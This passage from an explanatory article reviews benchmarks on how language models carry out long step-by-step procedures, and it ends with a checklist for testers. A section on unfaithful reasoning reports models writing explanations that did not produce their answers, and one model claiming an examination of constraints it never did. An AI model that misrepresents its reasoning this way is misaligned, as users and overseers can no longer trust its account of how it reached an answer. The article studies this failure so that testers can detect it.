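The runs that used Python code instead of written instructions also produced an odd result. On bubble sort, text-davinci-003 got every state right in six of ten traces but scored 0% on final answers. The last state of bubble sort is the sorted list, so the model had written the correct answer in those six traces. Most likely, the model put something else in the last line, which had to match exactly, or wrote the list in another form.

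### Prefix scores on other procedures

*ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula under the name prefix accuracy. Its 23 tasks are simple operations on strings, lists and whole numbers, such as deleting letters from a string one at a time. Each task has ten examples at every length from 2 to 25 steps, for a total of 5,520. The table shows average prefix accuracy and the share of traces that matched from start to finish.

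| Model | Prefix accuracy, 2–6 steps | 17–25 steps | Whole trace right, 2–6 steps | 17–25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.80 | 0.60 | 66% | 33% |
| o1-mini | 0.80 | 0.51 | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.34 | 40% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.26 | 46% | 12% |

The researchers also recorded whether the last state was right. A trace that matches at every step always ends in the right state, so the gap between the two scores is the share of all traces that end in the right state despite a wrong step. Averaged over the tasks, the curves for the two scores were almost identical, which suggests that few traces with a wrong step ended in the right state.

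About the same share of o1-preview's traces failed at the first step regardless of task length. Formatting may be partly responsible. The prompts tell the model to leave the initial state out of its list. If the model includes it, every later state moves down one place and the correct prefix has length zero, even though each state is right. GPT-4o converted all the answers to a fixed format before scoring, and it could have repaired some of these lists or damaged others. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their scores partly reflect this conversion.

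In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on six procedures with outputs of about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. In one procedure, the model follows a route through a list of cities, each with a single onward connection, so it never has to choose. To succeed, its whole trace has to match the correct one exactly. GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time at the shortest length, 77% at the middle one and 34% at the longest. In two other procedures, a number puzzle and a travel plan, the researchers checked only the final solution, so a model could skip steps without losing marks.

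They also divided the correct traces for two tasks into four equal parts and gave the model the correct text of all earlier parts before it wrote each one. Accuracy was still lower in the later parts. Self-conditioning cannot be the reason, because the context contained none of the model's own mistakes. The running-sum experiments had shown the same effect of length.

Token limits affected this benchmark as well. Ye and colleagues gave reasoning models 16,000 tokens because the models often could not finish with fewer, but some still ran out before solving the longest number puzzles.

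### 55,000 arithmetic procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026, since revised) reports a much larger check. Each of its 55,000 examples gives a model two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of 5 to 95 steps such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 - S2". Every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, at temperature 0 and with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When a model reached the limit without a correct answer, they ran it again with the longest context it supported, so truncation should explain few of the failures. They used six measures:

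| Measure | What it records | Change from 5 to 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | Whether the first answer in the required tags is right to three decimal places | 63% → 20% |
| Correct@Any | Whether any tagged answer in the output is right | Almost the same as above |
| Parseable answer rate | Whether the output contains a tagged answer at all | Down 24.6 points |
| Answer position | How far into the output the first tagged answer comes | No general trend reported |
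| Step-following behaviour | Whether the output has too few, too many or the right number of lines labelled "Step" | More outputs with too few |
| Correct prefix | The share of steps before the first wrong one | 88.8% → 28.4% |

The first two measures hardly differ, so a model that gave a wrong first answer almost never gave a right one later.

The last row covers only the ten models that showed their steps in at least half of their outputs. A step counts as correct if it follows from the model's own earlier values to within 0.1%, so an error carried forward does not count twice. Comparing the values directly with the reference executor's, at a tolerance of 1%, gives a similar decline, from 94.7% to 36.1%.

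The two percentages don't show that the average correct prefix grew from 4.4 steps in 5-step procedures to 27 steps in 95-step procedures. The models got further into the long procedures than a 5-step procedure allows, but covered a smaller share of them.

The formula $p^t$ fits these averages badly. If every step had the same chance of success, 63% at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95, but the measured figure is 20%. One reason is that the average combines strong models with weak ones and easy procedures with hard ones. Models did 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where values can become very large. Even when every value stayed below 100, however, accuracy fell from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so large numbers do not explain the whole decline.

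### Missing answers and missing steps

Outputs without a tagged answer made up 28.8% of failures at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95. If these shares apply to all 15 models, about 11% of outputs had no answer at 5 steps and 34% at 95, which fits the reported drop in the parseable answer rate. On the same assumption, accuracy among outputs with an answer still fell from about 71% to 31%, so missing answers made the overall decline steeper but did not cause most of it.

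Under-execution, where the output has fewer labelled steps than the procedure, increased in all 15 models, by 54 points for Qwen3-4B and 3 for gpt-oss-120b. This measure counts labels, so it can count a step as completed when the model has only copied out "Step 1: S3 = S1 + S2" without calculating anything. Panda and colleagues read 150 outputs and found that the label count had classified 132 correctly. In most of the other 18, it had counted copied instructions as completed steps.

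Answer position is also hard to interpret by itself, because two different patterns give a low value. In gpt-oss-120b, an early answer often meant that the output showed no steps. Qwen3-4B and two other models usually wrote all the steps, gave the answer within the first 100 to 200 tokens, and then continued with long run-on output.

The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. It includes the instruction "Show all intermediate steps clearly", but also requires that the output "must contain only the tagged answer". Panda and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and explain that they wanted the steps first and the answer last. A model that returned only the answer was following one of the two instructions. Gpt-oss-120b showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs but had the highest first-answer accuracy of any model, 60%. The contradiction was present at every procedure length,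 so it doesn't by itself explain why omissions increased with length, unless models were more likely to follow the answer-only instruction when the procedure was long.

The experiment also varied how far back a step could look for its values. With a look-back of 1, each step mainly continues from the previous result. With a look-back of 7, it can use any two of the last seven values. Average accuracy fell by 23.85 points between look-backs of 1 and 7. But the procedures with a look-back of 1 included easier ones that used a single operation, such as addition, while all the others mixed the four operations. On mixed procedures alone, among outputs with visible steps from the ten models, accuracy fell from 32.4% to 22.1%, so the longer look-back probably accounts for only part of the 23.85 points.

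The mix of first errors also changed with length. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but wrong or swapped inputs and skipped steps together rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. A calculator would not prevent these errors, because the model would give it the wrong numbers or not use it at all.

### Do right answers imply right steps?

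Zheng and colleagues considered it impractical to check every line of GPT-4's 260 traces, some of which run to about 100 lines. They argue that it is also unnecessary because each state depends on the one before, which makes a model less likely to pass all the tests with wrong steps as the algorithm gets more complex.

The results of Panda and colleagues show that a single right answer is weak evidence that every step was correct. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of all examples had a right answer despite a wrong step, which amounts to 29% to 41% of the right answers. Counting the steps is not enough either, since only 36.9% of the outputs with the right number of steps had every step correct.

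Not all of these wrong steps were serious. Ministral 14B and Magistral 24B had the most right answers with a wrong step, and both often rounded. Raising the allowed error from 0.1% to 1% increased Magistral's correct prefix from 52% to 85% and Ministral's from 52% to 79%. Rounding hardly mattered for NVIDIA's Nemotron 30B. But the part of its traces that matched the reference grew from 43% to 54% when the checker took the last value written for each variable instead of the first, so Nemotron had corrected some of its errors. Other errors may have been in steps that the answer doesn't need, such as the unused S6 in one printed example.

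The reverse also happened. Even when every step in Sarvam 30B's output was right, its first answer was right only 45% of the time.

These figures weaken the argument for GPT-4 less than they seem to, because the argument is about a model that passes every test, and none of the 15 models did. Zheng and colleagues also checked the states in 50 GPT-4 traces, and all were correct. In the stored outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2, which cover only some of the easier procedures, 98% of the right answers had correct steps. For weaker models, the argument fails even in Zheng and colleagues' own results. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved one breadth-first search problem without producing any fully correct trace for that algorithm, and text-davinci-003 did the same with one search-tree problem.

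### Written steps that did not produce the answer

A trace can be correct but unrelated to the answer. Panda and colleagues print an output from Mistral 7B for a five-step procedure whose result is 8. The model first answers 12, then writes an explanation in which every step is right and which ends with "Return S7 = 8", and then gives the final result as 12 again. A step checker would give this explanation a perfect score, although the answer cannot have come from it.

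*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways written reasoning can mislead. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Mistral's explanation comes after its answer but doesn't justify it, so it is closer to a spurious chain.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. A language model identified the steps that the stated argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these steps, and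 the researchers read every solution it flagged.

One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The correct answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then concluded that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, although it had not examined any constraints. Its example for n = 1 is also faulty, because it states b = 3 and c = 2 but calculates with b = 2 and c = 3. When the researchers showed the shortcut to the same model in a new conversation, it marked the step as invalid.

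Shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% also contained one, compared with 18.8% across all problems. In all three pairs of models from the same developer, the thinking model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one. The researchers regard their shortcut rates as a lower bound.

Arcuschin and colleagues also asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. GPT-4o mini gave systematically contradictory answers to 13% of the pairs, with a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget did so for 0.04%. They conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting an output than for certifying one.

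A reference executor makes execution traces easier to judge than proofs, but matching values do not show that the model used those values to compute later ones. To check, a tester can change one value in the trace and let the model continue. If the later values follow from the altered one, the model is using its own trace. Qwen3-8B passed this test when it kept counting from a planted wrong number.

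### Counting, where there are no steps to check

Some tests show only the model's final answer. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced one such test, Stable Counting Capacity. The model receives a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and must return the number of items. The test uses 16 rows of random length within a range and moves to a longer range if the error stays below 5%. Beyond a certain length, models stopped counting correctly and often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. About 5% of outputs contained no valid single number.

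The revised version, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), tested 205 models on one length after another. It now defines counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The prompt tells the model to return "only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation", so the reply cannot contain an execution trace.

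Reasoning models can still write steps before they reply, but this did not help on average. Across 77 models run with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, while the median number of tokens rose 224-fold. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical, since a model that notes "20 so far" cannot find the twentieth "a" again. When three of the models could write down a running value, they completed other tasks at lengths up to several times their counting capacity. GPT-5 lost count at about 100 items but correctly added up more than 2,000 words in the running-sum experiments, because each word was easy to find in the list.

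A low counting capacity is therefore poor evidence that a model will fail at a procedure with named variables or numbered lines. The measured capacity also varies with input format. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation and format for 6%. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one has a higher capacity.

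### A checking procedure

The following checks should catch most of the faults described so far. A tester should carry them out in this order, because a truncated output can look like an omission, and an omission can look like a wrong value.

1. Save the full output and log why it ended. If the model hit a token limit or wrote a stop sequence too early, rerun the example with the setting changed before blaming the model. Dai and Fan mark measurements that the token limit decided and leave them out of their claims about counting. When they raised the limit fourfold for 16 reasoning models that had used it up, capacity rose by a median of about a dozen items.

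2. Count the steps that contain a value, not just the labels. Record separately whether the output announces a gap, as with "...", or silently omits a step.

3. Compare each value with a reference executor, and also with the value that follows from the model's previous line. In the six-number sum, "22 + 4 = 26" fails the first comparison and passes the second, which identifies it as a carried error. Choose the tolerance in advance, and decide whether the first or the last value counts if the model corrects itself. The executor needs testing too. The one that Panda and colleagues print skips any line that causes an error. In ordinary Python, a division by zero could then leave a variable undefined and an earlier value in place of the final result. Leaving out procedures with infinite or undefined values changed their accuracy figures by at most half a point, so any harm was probably small.

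4. Score format failures separately. An answer without the required tags is a different problem from a wrong number, and combining them hides both. Publish the extraction rule as well. Panda and colleagues take the first tagged answer, while Dai and Fan take the last whole number in the reply.

5. Rerun the same inputs with each prompt device removed in turn: the stop word, the word ban, the written-out constants, the numbered lines. Compare the step scores as well as the final answers, since a device may prevent omissions without changing the result. If two devices do the same job, removing either one will make no difference, so the tester should also try the prompt without any of them. In the prompt that Panda and colleagues used, the first thing to remove is the rule that the output must contain only the answer.
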